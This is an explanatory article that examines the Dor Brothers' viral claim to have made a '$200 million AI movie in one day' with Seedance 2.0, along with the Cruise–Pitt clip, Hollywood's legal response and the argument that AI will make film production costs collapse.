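# The Dor Brothers' claim of a $200 million AI movie made in one day

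## Background: AI video, Seedance 2.0 and the Cruise–Pitt clip

In February 2026 the Dor Brothers, a Berlin studio that makes videos with artificial intelligence (AI), posted a clip of about three minutes called *Apex* on X and claimed to have made a $200 million film in one day. Hollywood was already in an uproar over a fifteen-second AI clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Commentators used both clips to argue that the cost of a big film would soon fall from hundreds of millions of dollars to almost nothing. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how people make such clips, a few film accounting terms, and the order of that month's events.

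### What a video generator does

A video generator is an AI model that turns text, images or other video into a short new clip without any new filming. Its developers train it on a very large collection of videos paired with descriptions until it can produce video that fits new descriptions. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise, like the snow on an untuned television, and remove a little of it at each of many steps to produce a clip. The user's description guides every step.

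The written instruction is called the prompt, and it can be short or long. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published both kinds in *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), the announcement of its video generator. One sample prompt is two sentences about a girl hanging out laundry. Another describes a pair of figure skaters in more than a hundred words, including the colour of the woman's dress and a small mistake in the man's spin. The model fills in whatever the user leaves out. OpenAI warned users to expect surprises from short prompts in a guide to its own generator, Sora 2, and said the model might not reliably follow long ones either. So people commonly generate a shot several times and keep the best attempt.

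Seedance 2.0 users can add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips to a text prompt, and ask the model to copy particular things from them. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, gave the example of a user who films a camera movement and has the model repeat it in a new scene. People who say they made a video "with a prompt" can therefore have done very different amounts of work, which matters for the Cruise–Pitt clip below.

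Seedance 2.0 generates between 4 and 15 seconds of video at a time, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* in the AI newsletter The Batch. Limits like this exist mainly because the model has to keep all the frames of a clip consistent with one another. As a clip gets longer, the computing work tends to grow faster than its length, and small errors in a face or a coat have more time to build up. A single generation can include several shots, and a user can ask the model to extend an existing clip. Even so, three minutes of film at 15 seconds per clip takes at least twelve generations. Someone then has to choose among the attempts, put the chosen clips in order, trim them and smooth the sound between them.

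The maximum clip length has risen since February. Seedance 2.5, the successor model ByteDance introduced on 31 July in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), generates up to 30 seconds in one pass. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) suggests that another version is weeks away.

### What film people mean by cost

A film's production budget covers the cost of making the finished film, including the script, cast, shoot, editing and visual effects. Visual effects, or VFX, are images that artists create or alter by computer after filming, such as explosions and collapsing cities. The production budget excludes marketing, which is what the distributor spends on trailers, advertising and publicity.

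### The Cruise–Pitt clip

Most reports give Thursday 12 February as the release date of Seedance 2.0, the date on ByteDance's launch post. But ByteDance wrote in that post that it had "recently launched" the model, and The Decoder had described it while it was still in public testing on Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese website. So some people had access before the official launch, which would explain how the most famous Seedance clip came out a day before it.

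Ruairi Robinson posted that clip on X on Wednesday 11 February. Deseret News (2026) described him as an Oscar-nominated Irish filmmaker, and Screen Daily as a visual effects artist and writer-director. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2" and joked that if the people who keep saying Hollywood is "cooked" (finished) are right, maybe those people are cooked too. Rhett Reese, a co-writer of *Deadpool & Wolverine*, reposted the clip with a much gloomier forecast. TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video* reported that the clip had more than 1.2 million views on X by the time the studios' trade body responded on Thursday.

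The claim that two lines of text produced the fight is in doubt. Aron Peterson, a software developer with experience in post-production, thought the clip looked too good. Peterson argued that other Seedance demonstrations had the usual errors, and that generators are poor at imitating the shake of a handheld camera, which this clip had. According to Kotaku, Peterson then looked on Seedance's website and within seconds found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. ByteDance had used that footage to demonstrate an anime-style fight. Peterson posted a comparison of the two videos on YouTube.

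If that is what happened, Robinson's sentence could be literally true but misleading. The two lines of text would have told the model to put new faces and a rooftop on a fight that people had already choreographed, performed and filmed. Robinson did not say in his post whether he had used reference footage.

But the evidence for Peterson's account is incomplete. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI* treated the theory sympathetically but could not confirm that the stunt footage was on Seedance's site, and said it might be behind a paywall. The Decoder also reported that the beta version blocked realistic human faces in uploaded material. If the block was working that week, the faces of Cruise and Pitt probably came from the model's training, not from photographs Robinson supplied. But the block should also have stopped an ordinary user from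 uploading footage of stuntmen with their faces showing, unless ByteDance exempted its own samples. On balance, the clip is good evidence of how convincing fifteen seconds of AI video could look in February 2026, but much weaker evidence of what a two-line prompt can do alone.

### The response from studios and actors

The first institutional response came on 12 February from the Motion Picture Association (MPA, 2026), the trade body whose seven members include Disney, Netflix, Sony and Universal. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that Seedance 2.0 had used American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day, and told ByteDance to stop. Rivkin did not name a video, but the press generally took his statement as a response to the Cruise–Pitt clip.

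Disney went further and sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on Friday 13 February, a formal demand to stop that often comes before a lawsuit. Axios obtained a copy (*Scoop*, 2026). Disney's lawyer, David Singer, accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab" and of supplying Seedance with a pirated library of Disney characters, including Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. Disney objected both to the clips users were making and to ByteDance's use of Disney films to train the model. Disney had shown it was open to AI video the year before, when it agreed to license material to OpenAI for Sora and to invest $1 billion in the company.

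SAG-AFTRA, the union of American film and television actors, also objected that Friday. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* reported that the union condemned the "unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses" and said that this undercut performers' ability to earn a living. Copyright protects films and characters but not an actor's face, so the union's objection arguably applies more directly than the studios' to a clip of two real people fighting on an anonymous roof. SAG-AFTRA also had a practical reason to object, because it was negotiating a new contract with the studios and protection against AI was among its priorities. The old contract was due to expire at the end of June. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups to which the union belongs, called on the authorities to use "every legal tool at their disposal".

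Paramount Skydance sent its own letter on 14 February, alleging "blatant infringement", according to Resonate's *Stealing Isn't Innovation* (2026). Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony sent letters within days of Paramount's. In its letter, quoted by ArcaMax, Warner complained of "a deliberate design choice" by ByteDance to train the model on the studio's material.

ByteDance replied on Monday 16 February that it respected intellectual property rights, had heard the concerns about Seedance 2.0 and would strengthen its safeguards. It did not say what it would change, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) pointed out a few weeks later.

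That did not satisfy the studios. On Friday 20 February the MPA sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement", wrote that it needed "far more than general statements", and gave ByteDance until 27 February to explain in writing what it had done. By then five of the MPA's seven members had sent their own letters. When ByteDance later added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut, it blocked users of the app from uploading images of real faces or copyrighted characters. The Batch noted that it was unclear whether the safeguards also covered people who used the model through other companies' services.

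The dispute between ByteDance and the MPA has since cooled. On 17 August they signed a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image models, but TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* found few details of what it requires. That month Disney also agreed to let TikTok users make short videos with characters and clips from its Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* libraries, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). ByteDance still faces a separate American lawsuit alleging that it copied YouTube videos to train other video models, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (October 2026).

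### When the Dor Brothers posted

The Cruise–Pitt clip seems to have appeared a few days before the Dor Brothers' clip, though accounts of that February often treat the two as simultaneous. Robinson posted the Cruise–Pitt clip on Wednesday 11 February. Geo News (2026), a Pakistani outlet, reported on Tuesday 17 February that the Dor Brothers had made their claim "earlier this week". Taken at face value, that means Monday the 16th, or possibly Sunday or that Tuesday. The same article nevertheless tells the story with the Dor Brothers first and the Cruise–Pitt fight second.

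This is weak evidence for an exact date, because Geo News didn't date the post and its article is imprecise elsewhere. It says SAG-AFTRA demanded an outright ban on AI creations featuring real film stars, but the union's statement, as TheWrap printed it, contains no such demand. The evidence supports only "about 16 February". On that dating, the Dor Brothers posted about five days after the other post, but in a different calendar week.

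By the evening of Saturday 14 February, the MPA and SAG-AFTRA had issued their statements, and Disney and Paramount had sent their letters. If *Apex* came out after that weekend, it cannot have caused the alarm in Hollywood. The Dor Brothers' audience had just spent several days hearing that AI video might end the film industry, so a claim to have made a $200 million movie in one day was likely to spread further than it would have a month earlier. It is not known whether the studio planned this timing. Seedance 2.0 had officially been out for about four days by then, so the Dor Brothers could have used it, but the dates alone do not show that they did.

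## What the Dor Brothers claimed and what they released

The Dor Brothers wrote on X that they had "just made a $200,000,000 AI movie in just one day". *$200 Million Movie in a Day?* (2026), a column on the conservative American site PJ Media, says the release was on a Monday, so the date was almost certainly 16 February.

The video had millions of views on X by the next day, according to Geo News. The studio later said it got 20 million views within 48 hours, in *The Dor Brothers*, a profile the studio wrote for the agency directory DesignRush. It didn't say whether that figure covered X alone or several platforms. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so view counts don't show how many people watched all three minutes.

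### The clip itself

*Apex* is a science fiction action piece, set at least partly in New York, in which a city collapses around an AI-generated heroine. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, described explosions, large-scale destruction, wide views of the city and the sweeping camera movements of a big studio film. Neither Samaa nor PJ Media described a plot. Samaa reported that some viewers complained of weak storytelling and thin characters, and felt the video was closer to a technical demonstration than a finished film.

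The visuals were better received, and many viewers praised how real they looked. The PJ Media columnist thought the effects were "probably at least as good" as those in the latest Marvel film. The heroine impressed the columnist less, but seemed good enough for a streaming show that people half-watch while looking at their phones. The columnist was giving an impression of a short video and did not compare it shot by shot with a Marvel film.

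The best-known mistake in *Apex* is that palm trees grow in New York. Viewers also complained that things moved or broke in ways that real objects wouldn't.

These errors are stronger evidence of the technology's limits if the studio tried hard to remove them. Its head, Yonatan Dor, had said two years earlier, in Digital Camera World's *Anyone who's complaining about AI now will use it later*, that he doesn't much care about a sixth finger in a viral video, because the audience knows what it is watching, but that he spends more time fixing fingers in a commercial for a big brand. *Apex* was a viral video, and someone at the studio could have spotted the palm trees and generated the shot again, so the palm trees are probably a sign of haste or indifference. The physics errors may be harder to fix, since another attempt at the same shot can easily go wrong in a different way.

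### "Movie", "100% AI" and "$200,000,000"

PJ Media's columnist responded to the "movie" claim with "Well, no" and called the video a trailer. The Academy that awards the Oscars requires a feature film to run for more than 40 minutes, and most big-budget films last about two hours. A trailer normally advertises a longer film, but there is no sign that a longer *Apex* exists. In its DesignRush profile, the studio calls *Apex* "our AI action film", which is easier to defend because the word "film" includes short films.

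The word "movie" did mislead people. In June 2026, StreamingMeme (2026), a news aggregator for the streaming industry, ran an item headlined *Dor Brothers studio creates feature film in one day using 100% AI*. The item called the ability to make "a full-length film in a single day" a significant technical milestone. A full-length film would have been one, but the studio had released a three-minute video. Anyone who read the post without playing the video could have made the same mistake.

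The video was labelled "100% AI", which is mainly a claim about where the pictures came from. Samaa TV reported that the studio said it had used no cameras, actors, real sets or conventional visual effects process. Nothing in the coverage contradicts this, and nobody seems to have found stunt footage behind *Apex* like that suspected in the Cruise–Pitt clip. In 2024, Dor told Digital Camera World that his studio generates its videos from scratch and does not put new faces on existing footage, but he was speaking generally about other videos, so his statement only mildly supports the claim about this one.

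Some readers took the label to mean that people had done almost nothing, which is almost certainly wrong. PJ Media's columnist wrote that there were "only prompts" fed to a server farm. But the studio tells prospective clients that its staff write the idea, prepare storyboards and handle "editing, sound and colour as on any film". Samaa reported that AI "assisted" with the concept, scenes and editing of *Apex*, which also implies that people were involved. The studio has not released credits, so it is unclear how many people worked on the clip or which of these jobs they did by hand.

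The $200 million figure is the most misleading part of the claim, because in the film business it would normally refer to the production budget. Samaa TV explained that it referred to the "production value" typical of a blockbuster, meaning how expensive *Apex* looks on screen, rather than to the budget. PJ Media's columnist understood it the same way, as a trailer for what "looks like it could be" a $200 million production.

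The $200 million figure is an estimate, by the people selling the video, of what viewers might think a film with such images had cost. The coverage does not explain how the studio arrived at it. The Dor Brothers did not name a film they were comparing *Apex* with or give a visual effects company's quote for the same shots, so they could have claimed $100 million or $300 million on the same evidence.

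### Tools, hours and spending

The remaining part of the claim, "in just one day", is hard to assess because there is too little information about how the work was done. The studio repeats the claim in its DesignRush profile, and Samaa TV gave the time as 24 hours. One person working from nine to five and a team of ten working around the clock would both have taken a day. The day may also have covered only the later part of the work, if the studio already had a script, a design for the heroine and a plan for the shots.

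In the same profile, the studio says a team of three finished 15 minutes of film in under seven days for *The Good Guy*, made for the internet celebrity Logan Paul. But it gives no team size or number of hours for *Apex*.

It does not name a video generator for *Apex* there either. Samaa TV came closest to naming one, reporting that the Dor Brothers had used tools on their own DorLabs platform. But a product listed as Dor Labs on the directory Future Tools works with still images. It turns one picture or prompt into a grid of nine storyboard frames, suggests alternative shots and increases the resolution of the chosen ones. If this is the platform Samaa meant, the studio could have used it to plan *Apex* and produce starting images for the shots, but would have needed another tool to animate them.

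The something else may have been Seedance 2.0, given the timing. The studio lists BytePlus, ByteDance's arm for business customers, among its clients, but it also lists Google, Pika Labs and Hailuo AI, which all offer rival video generators. The client list therefore doesn't show which one the studio used.

Dor's habits suggest that the studio used a mixture of tools for *Apex*. In 2024 he said that his studio used more or less every animation program available and chose between them shot by shot. In a late 2025 interview for Creative Bloq's *They made Trump a gangster, but there's more to The Dor Brothers*, he said that he preferred Google's Veo 3 for dialogue and "Halo AI", probably Hailuo, for movement, and that his tools changed every week. The studio would have had an obvious reason to try Seedance 2.0, a major new model that had just come out, but no source found so far shows that it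 used the model for *Apex*.

The studio has also given no figure for what *Apex* really cost. Dor said in 2024 that he was spending thousands a month on subscriptions to AI tools. A studio with such subscriptions could count only the extra spending on a clip, which might be little or nothing, or it could arrive at a much higher cost by including a share of the monthly bills and a day's wages for everyone involved.

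Kait Walsh of WPRI, a television station in Rhode Island, interviewed Dor for a segment called "AI Explained", which is the source of StreamingMeme's June item. StreamingMeme's summary repeats the claim that Dor produced *Apex* in a single day with AI alone, but includes nothing about tools, staff or money. The central claim is therefore still supported only by the studio's word. A dated history of generations from the studio's accounts would settle most of the matter by showing which models the studio used, how many attempts it made and when it started.

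### The studio

Yonatan Dor, an Israeli who was 28 in mid-2025, runs the Dor Brothers studio and gives most of its interviews. According to The Spectator's *AI is revolutionizing the film industry*, the identity of any other brother "remains a mystery", and it is unclear whether there is one. Reporters usually place the studio in Berlin, though its DesignRush profile mentions companies in the United States and Lisbon. Know Your Meme's *The Dor Brothers' AI Politicians Videos* dates the company to 2019 and its switch to AI to 2022. The studio gives 2022 as its founding year, perhaps counting from that switch.

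Before that, Dor had made videos with film crews and expensive shoots. He came across an early AI image generator in 2022 and was soon spending eight to twelve hours a day making pictures with it and selling his services online, according to Thompson's mid-2025 New York Times profile, *How a video studio embraced AI and stormed the internet*. This experience gave him a head start when generators became able to produce video.

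The studio was still small when Thompson wrote about it, with four full-time staff besides Dor and scores of freelancers. The year before, Dor had said the company had twelve people, and the studio's page on the freelance marketplace Fiverr lists 15 employees. These higher counts probably include some of the regular freelancers. The studio told Thompson that its revenue from commercial projects had passed $1 million in 2024.

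It became famous for satirical videos, released from August 2024, in which AI versions of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Elon Musk and other public figures behave like gangsters, usually to loud rap music. The most popular, which opens with Trump smoking in a limousine, had more than 16 million views on YouTube by mid-2025. Dor told The Spectator that he turns off advertising on these videos, which he estimated costs him half a million euros a year. He gave artistic reasons, but also said that people are less likely to sue him over satire he doesn't profit from.

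The studio earns its money from clients its videos attract. "Viral videos are our fuel," said Omer Shiby, the studio's head of operations, in a conference talk covered by Calcalist's *From viral clips to Snoop Dogg*. Shiby said the studio had not invested in marketing, and that its growing reputation had led to music videos, including one for Snoop Dogg, and work for brands such as Hugo Boss. According to the DesignRush profile, projects now start at $15,000 and most take two to six weeks after the client approves a brief.

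A post like the one about *Apex* is therefore the closest thing the studio has to an advertising campaign. It seems to have worked, because the studio now cites the clip's 20 million views near the top of its profile. The Dor Brothers had a commercial interest in using the most striking wording they could get away with, and calling the clip a three-minute trailer that looks expensive would have drawn less attention. That interest doesn't make the claim false, since a studio that really could make such a clip in a day would also have good reason to say so.

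Dor may also have had investors in mind, as he had in the past. In 2024 he said the main purpose of the viral videos was to find backing for a television series about AI, for which he already had a script. A year later he told Creative Bloq that he had eight scripts ready and wanted to make a film with a well-known cast. Deadline's *Feted By Joe Rogan, Collabing With Snoop Dogg* (December 2025) described him in its headline as a filmmaker "Who Has Hollywood In His Sights".

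The Dor Brothers had tried for a blockbuster look before *Apex*. In 2025 they released *Vorex*, which Thompson described as a science fiction action trailer reminiscent of *The Matrix*, and *The Fountain*, a gory six-minute film about sailors and mermaids. Thompson thought both had the makings of real productions. *Apex* became a much bigger story because of the claimed $200 million price tag and one-day production.

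### The $3 million film that Dor would have refused

A few months before *Apex*, Dor had been much more cautious about what AI could do. He told Creative Bloq he would say no if someone offered him $3 million to make a 90-minute AI film. "I won't waste their money or my time," he said, adding that he would tell them to come back when the technology was ready.

Dor objected because he thought the tools could not produce a 90-minute film to a standard he would put his name to. The $3 million fee can hardly have been too low for his usual kind of work. It would have paid $100,000 for every three minutes, which is about the length of *Apex*, and that is more than six times the $15,000 at which the studio's projects start.

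In the same interview, Dor objected to the idea that AI makes production "cheaper and faster". "That's not what we do," he said, and told anyone who wanted cheaper to "go to the next guy". The *Apex* post advertised both qualities. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Dor also said the studio had once finished a satirical video the day after the event it mocked. Clients were paying for judgement and polish, while the studio showed off its speed in its own videos, including *Apex*.

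Some of the technology had since improved in the way Dor wanted. In mid-2025 he told Thompson that he was waiting for tools that would let him upload a character's face, voice and clothes and keep that person the same from scene to scene. "And then we're really starting to compete with Hollywood," he said. By February 2026, Seedance 2.0 offered something close to this, since it accepted reference images, video and audio. But a model that accepts a picture of a face may still fail to keep the face consistent over hundreds of shots. Dor also told Creative Bloq that he hoped to be able to ask for Mount Olympus, see it appear, and then change the light or add a character while everything else stayed the same.

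None of the coverage of *Apex* reports Dor saying that the tools had reached that point, or that he would now take the $3 million. His longer-term forecasts were bold but allowed for years of further development. In September 2025 The Spectator reported his prediction that within five years AI would easily learn from footage of an actor and then play any role as that person.

He probably meant both statements. A studio can make three impressive minutes in a day, with one heroine and little story, and still be unable to make a coherent ninety-minute film. If so, shortly before his studio made the "$200,000,000 AI movie", its head did not believe he could deliver a feature-length film for $3 million. He may have changed his mind since, but the longest film in the studio's DesignRush profile, which it wrote some time after *Apex*, was *The Good Guy*, at 15 minutes.

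## The argument that film costs would collapse

Few people who responded to *Apex* were as cautious as Dor. Within three days of its release, commentators had used it to announce the end of Hollywood, or of films altogether. Others had already written much the same about the Cruise–Pitt clip. Some of these commentators expected blockbusters to become almost free to make, while others feared that people in the industry would lose their jobs, which could happen even if films stayed expensive.

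### Who argued from which clip

Few people based an argument on both clips, and the outlets that covered them together were mostly reporting the news. Geo News called *Apex* a "provocation" and the Cruise–Pitt clip a "shockwave". ARY News' *Dor Brothers, Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI Video Shakes Hollywood* (2026) is nearly the same article in different words, so it adds no independent evidence. Daily Times' *Hollywood faces AI crisis after Dor Brothers' viral film* (2026) covered the same material a day later. All three reported fears about actors' jobs and faces, and none forecast what films would cost.

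Individual commentators generally based their arguments on one clip. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool & Wolverine*, was responding only to the Cruise–Pitt clip when he wrote "It's likely over for us" on 11 February, about five days before *Apex* came out. The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning* reproduces the posts that followed. Reese predicted that "in next to no time" one person at a computer would be able to make a movie "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". He thought the movie would be bad if that person had no talent, but "tremendous" if they had Christopher Nolan's talent.

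Some readers took this for enthusiasm, but Reese corrected them in a later post, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over" after seeing another crappy AI video*. He wrote that he was "terrified" because many people he loved could lose their careers and he was at risk himself. His forecast was therefore mainly about jobs. A film that one person can make would be cheap, but Reese gave no figure and did not discuss budgets.

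David Manney, writing in PJ Media (2026) on 13 February, based his argument only on the Cruise–Pitt clip. He expected creators to invent new digital heroes, who would have no agents and collect no residuals (the payments actors get when a broadcaster or streaming service reuses their work). He thought outsiders could make "high-quality films on modest budgets" without a studio's approval.

Jeffrey Towson, a digital strategy consultant, made the fullest version of the argument in a podcast he recorded about a week after Seedance 2.0 was released. Towson had watched the rooftop fight and many other Seedance clips, and concluded that "Hollywood's cooked". He reasoned that film studios have little hold over their customers, who don't subscribe to a studio and can easily watch something else. In his view, studios are protected mostly by their ability to put $200 million or more into one film,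 and by the cluster of specialist firms in Los Angeles that they spend it on. He argued that they lose this protection if "two dudes" in a dorm room can make an *Avengers* film.

Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, a commentary of 18 February 2026 on Chinese video models and American influence, makes a similar case. Its author had judged three AI film festivals the year before. The commentary credits Hollywood with three advantages: high-quality production on a large scale, access to funding, and worldwide distribution. It argues that video generators would collapse the production advantage, make the funding irrelevant and, together with online distribution, greatly weaken the studios' control over what reaches audiences. It says Seedance 2.0 could potentially produce a traditional million-dollar scene for "tens of dollars".

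The best-known reactions to *Apex* contained less argument. The Indian director Ram Gopal Varma reposted it on 18 February with the comment "If this is not the end of films, I don't know what is" (Kulkarni, *Ram Gopal Varma On Viral $200M AI Film Claim*). Zachary Levi, the star of *Shazam!*, also reposted it and asked whether people were paying attention yet. Netflix Junkie's *Are. We. Paying. Attention. Yet??* (2026) reported that Levi had shared many Seedance videos as warnings. He did not think AI output could rival human creativity yet, but expected it to become indistinguishable from human work. Neither man seems to have made a forecast about budgets.

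Stephen Green of PJ Media, who called *Apex* a trailer, contrasted it in his 19 February column with effects films whose credits list huge teams of computer animators. He wrote that graphics cards had done that work for *Apex* for "free", and that the AI heroine was much cheaper than hiring Zendaya. He suggested that AI might put 90% of Hollywood out of work, but wrote that he didn't pretend to know how far the technology would go.

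The two clips supported different parts of the case. The Cruise–Pitt clip showed famous faces. Stars can be among the largest costs of a big film, so a convincing free copy of one would save a lot of money. The Ankler's *When Pitt Fought Cruise* emphasized that no agents had negotiated, no actors had signed contracts and no executive had approved a budget before the clip appeared. *Apex* had no stars, but it was twelve times as long, it showed a collapsing city rather than a bare rooftop, and the Dor Brothers had attached a $200 million figure to it.

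Nobody could legally sell a film with the scale of *Apex* and the cast of the Cruise–Pitt clip without the actors' permission, as Manney acknowledged. A producer would have to pay the stars or use an invented character, as the Dor Brothers did. An invented character is much cheaper but has no existing fans.

The forecast was also older than either clip, and some commentators who already believed it found new evidence for it in February 2026. The A.V. Club complained that the directors Joe and Anthony Russo had been promoting the same idea for years, and noted that Joe Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies. In early 2023, when video generators were still very poor, Towson had called generative AI a mortal threat to Disney, Netflix and most Hollywood studios. He admitted that he tends to bring up the predictions he got right.

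### The five premises

Hardly anyone set out the reasoning in steps. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The clip looks like footage from a blockbuster.
2. It cost almost nothing to make.
3. A method that works for three minutes will work for two hours.
4. Footage is most of what a film's budget buys.
5. Audiences will pay for the cheap film as readily as for the expensive one.

The conclusion that films costing hundreds of millions of dollars will soon cost almost nothing follows only if all five premises are true. If the clip doesn't look like a blockbuster, its cost isn't evidence of what a blockbuster would cost to make. If the clip wasn't cheap, there is no saving. If the method breaks down after a few minutes, it can make trailers cheaper but not full-length films. If footage is a small part of the budget, a producer who gets it for free still has to pay for most of the film. And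 if audiences prefer the expensive film, studios have a good reason to keep making it.

The table shows how the commentators who gave reasons treated each premise. "Assumed" means that the commentator's conclusion depends on the premise, but the commentator gave no argument for the premise.

| Commentator | Looks like a blockbuster | Cost almost nothing | Works at full length | Footage is most of the budget | Audiences will pay |
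|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese, The Express Tribune | Stated | Assumed | Predicted | Assumed | Not addressed |
| Manney, PJ Media | Stated | "Modest budgets" | Assumed | Assumed | Stated |
| Towson | Stated | Stated | Predicted | Argued | Viewers yes, high prices no |
| Asia Society | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Green, PJ Media | Stated | Stated | Assumed | Assumed | For streaming only |

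All five thought the pictures were good enough to compete, or very nearly. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* quoted a Daily Beast critic, Nick Schager, who found the fight "virtually indistinguishable from reality". But people were watching on X, usually on a phone or a computer, and flaws are much easier to see on a cinema screen. Geo News reported that some studios and technologists did not think AI could yet produce true 4K films (about 4,000 pixels wide) for theatres. Towson noticed odd movements and voices that weren't quite right in some clips, but he expected developers to fix the remaining problems in "a month or two at most".

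There is good evidence that the computer time was cheap. ByteDance's cloud business charged about $0.14 per second for Seedance 2.0, according to TechNode (2026), so three minutes would cost about $25 if the maker kept every second. Asia Society's *China 5* reported that one user made a two-minute science fiction short for about $45. Towson said his own clips took five to ten minutes each and cost nothing or "a couple cents". At ByteDance's price a 15-second clip would cost about $2, so he may have used free credits. None of these figures includes wages, so they don't measure a whole production budget.

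The step from three minutes to two hours got much less attention. Green wrote as if the method behind the trailer would also produce the film. Reese predicted the step without giving reasons. Towson argued that users were already making two- to three-minute videos, about the length of many Hollywood scenes, and repeated a rumour that Seedance 3.0 would generate coherent films of 10 to 18 minutes in one pass. In his written version, creators would release trailers first and then turn the popular ones into short films and half-hour episodes, beginning with animation, action and science fiction.

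That order of events is sensible, but the rumour was a poor basis for a timetable. Ten months later, ByteDance had still not released Seedance 3.0. A film also has to keep its characters, places and story consistent from one scene to the next, and making good scenes separately does not guarantee that. Rajkumar Hirani, an Indian director who is enthusiastic about AI and wants to make a short film with it, told Variety India that a full AI film was still time-consuming and took "considerable effort".

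Green and Levi could reply that the technology doesn't have to be ready now. Green compared *Apex* with the AI video of 2024, which he thought barely counted as video, and observed that viewers were now complaining about the species of tree. The improvement was real and very fast, which makes it more likely that the pictures will hold up on a large screen and may also be a reason to expect longer films. But better pictures are not evidence about a film's other costs or what audiences want, so the trend in picture quality cannot support the whole argument.

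Only Towson offered much of an argument about what a budget buys. He claimed that a film made with Seedance needs neither actors nor specialist firms, and he listed some of the workers he had in mind, from sound crews to cue card makers. If he is right, generated footage replaces the shoot as well as the effects. Some people instead expect AI to be used within conventional films, which would save much less. For example, if visual effects take a quarter of a $200 million budget and AI makes them 90% cheaper, the film still costs $155 million.

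The industry generally expected AI to make some production work much more efficient, but not to make overall costs collapse. McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, published a few months before the clips, reported that studio executives expected efficiency gains of up to 80 to 90% in visual effects and 3D models. But McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* estimated that AI might affect only about 20% of spending on original content over five years, and that spending would not necessarily disappear. Several executives also told McKinsey that AI output was not yet good enough to cause serious disruption. Lake (2025), in *TV and movies are so expensive to produce*, had concluded in Fortune the previous summer that AI might make production more efficient but probably wouldn't reduce its cost by much. These forecasts come partly from people whose businesses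 depend on expensive production, and some predate Seedance 2.0, but they are based on knowledge of how production budgets are spent, which the viral clips couldn't provide.

Manney, the most confident about audiences, wrote that viewers want tension, humour and characters worth following, and don't care whether a scene took twenty takes or a powerful graphics card. That may well be true of many viewers, but he cited no evidence. Green recommended the heroine of *Apex* only for streaming shows that people half-watch and have already paid for through a subscription. A film that holds their attention at home may not persuade them to buy a cinema ticket.

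Towson's evidence was his own estimate that he had watched 30 to 40% less Netflix and YouTube that week because he was watching Seedance clips. The clips were free, though, and many of them starred Godzilla, Wolverine or Walter White from *Breaking Bad*, characters that other people had spent decades and a great deal of money making famous. His experience is reasonable evidence that AI clips can compete for attention while they are new, but weak evidence that people would pay for a two-hour film about characters they had never heard of.

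In a follow-up, Towson argued that the price of video would fall to roughly the cost of the computing behind it, making it even harder to earn money directly from content. He estimated that a viral ten-minute AI video cost about $2 in compute and earned $1.50 to $4 in advertising for every thousand views. That cost looks far too low for a model like Seedance 2.0, since ten minutes at $0.14 per second comes to $84. His general point still holds, though. If everyone can make a film for almost nothing, a great many people will, and most of them will earn almost nothing.

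Parts of the argument could support a more modest forecast. If AI reliably produces convincing effects shots and some viewers will accept them, certain films should get cheaper, especially animation and effects-heavy films for streaming services. That would be a big change for the industry, though a much smaller one than making a blockbuster for almost nothing.

### Other readings of the clips

One response to *Apex* was that AI would benefit studios and harm their workers. On this view, studios would still have things a video generator can't supply, such as famous characters, distribution and the marketing that gets millions of people to watch the same film, but would use AI to employ fewer effects artists, set builders and camera crew. This is easier to believe than a collapse in the cost of whole films, because a studio can use AI for single shots without needing it to generate a coherent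 two-hour film.

Even Towson agreed with some of this. He listed the owners of popular characters among the winners, and firms and individuals with specialised production skills among the losers. But he and the Asia Society commentary both expressed doubt that distribution would protect the studios for long, since anyone can already reach a worldwide audience online. A film released online still has to compete with thousands of others for viewers, though, and studios have more money to spend on attracting them than two people in a dorm room.

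Job losses wouldn't necessarily make films cheaper either. A studio executive told McKinsey that when the cost of effects has fallen in the past, "the movie doesn't get cheaper", because studios spend the savings to make it look better. If that pattern continues, the forecast about budgets could be wrong even if Reese is right to worry about careers. The pattern might break if audiences stopped noticing the improvements, or if cheap competitors forced studios to cut budgets. Past savings on effects were also presumably smaller than the ones executives now expect.

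Sceptics thought the *Apex* post was simply hype, and the studio did have a commercial motive. Netflix Junkie reported, without giving a source, that the studio had made the clip with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and its own DorLabs platform. If so, the post also advertised both products. The Asia Society commentary raised a similar suspicion about the AI industry, suggesting that companies may let users generate copyrighted characters at launch to create buzz.

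A motive to exaggerate is a reason to distrust the parts of the claim that viewers can't check, mainly that the clip was made in one day and at low cost. It matters less for the look of the clip, which anyone can judge by watching. Many people who repeated the argument, including Reese, had nothing obvious to gain from it.

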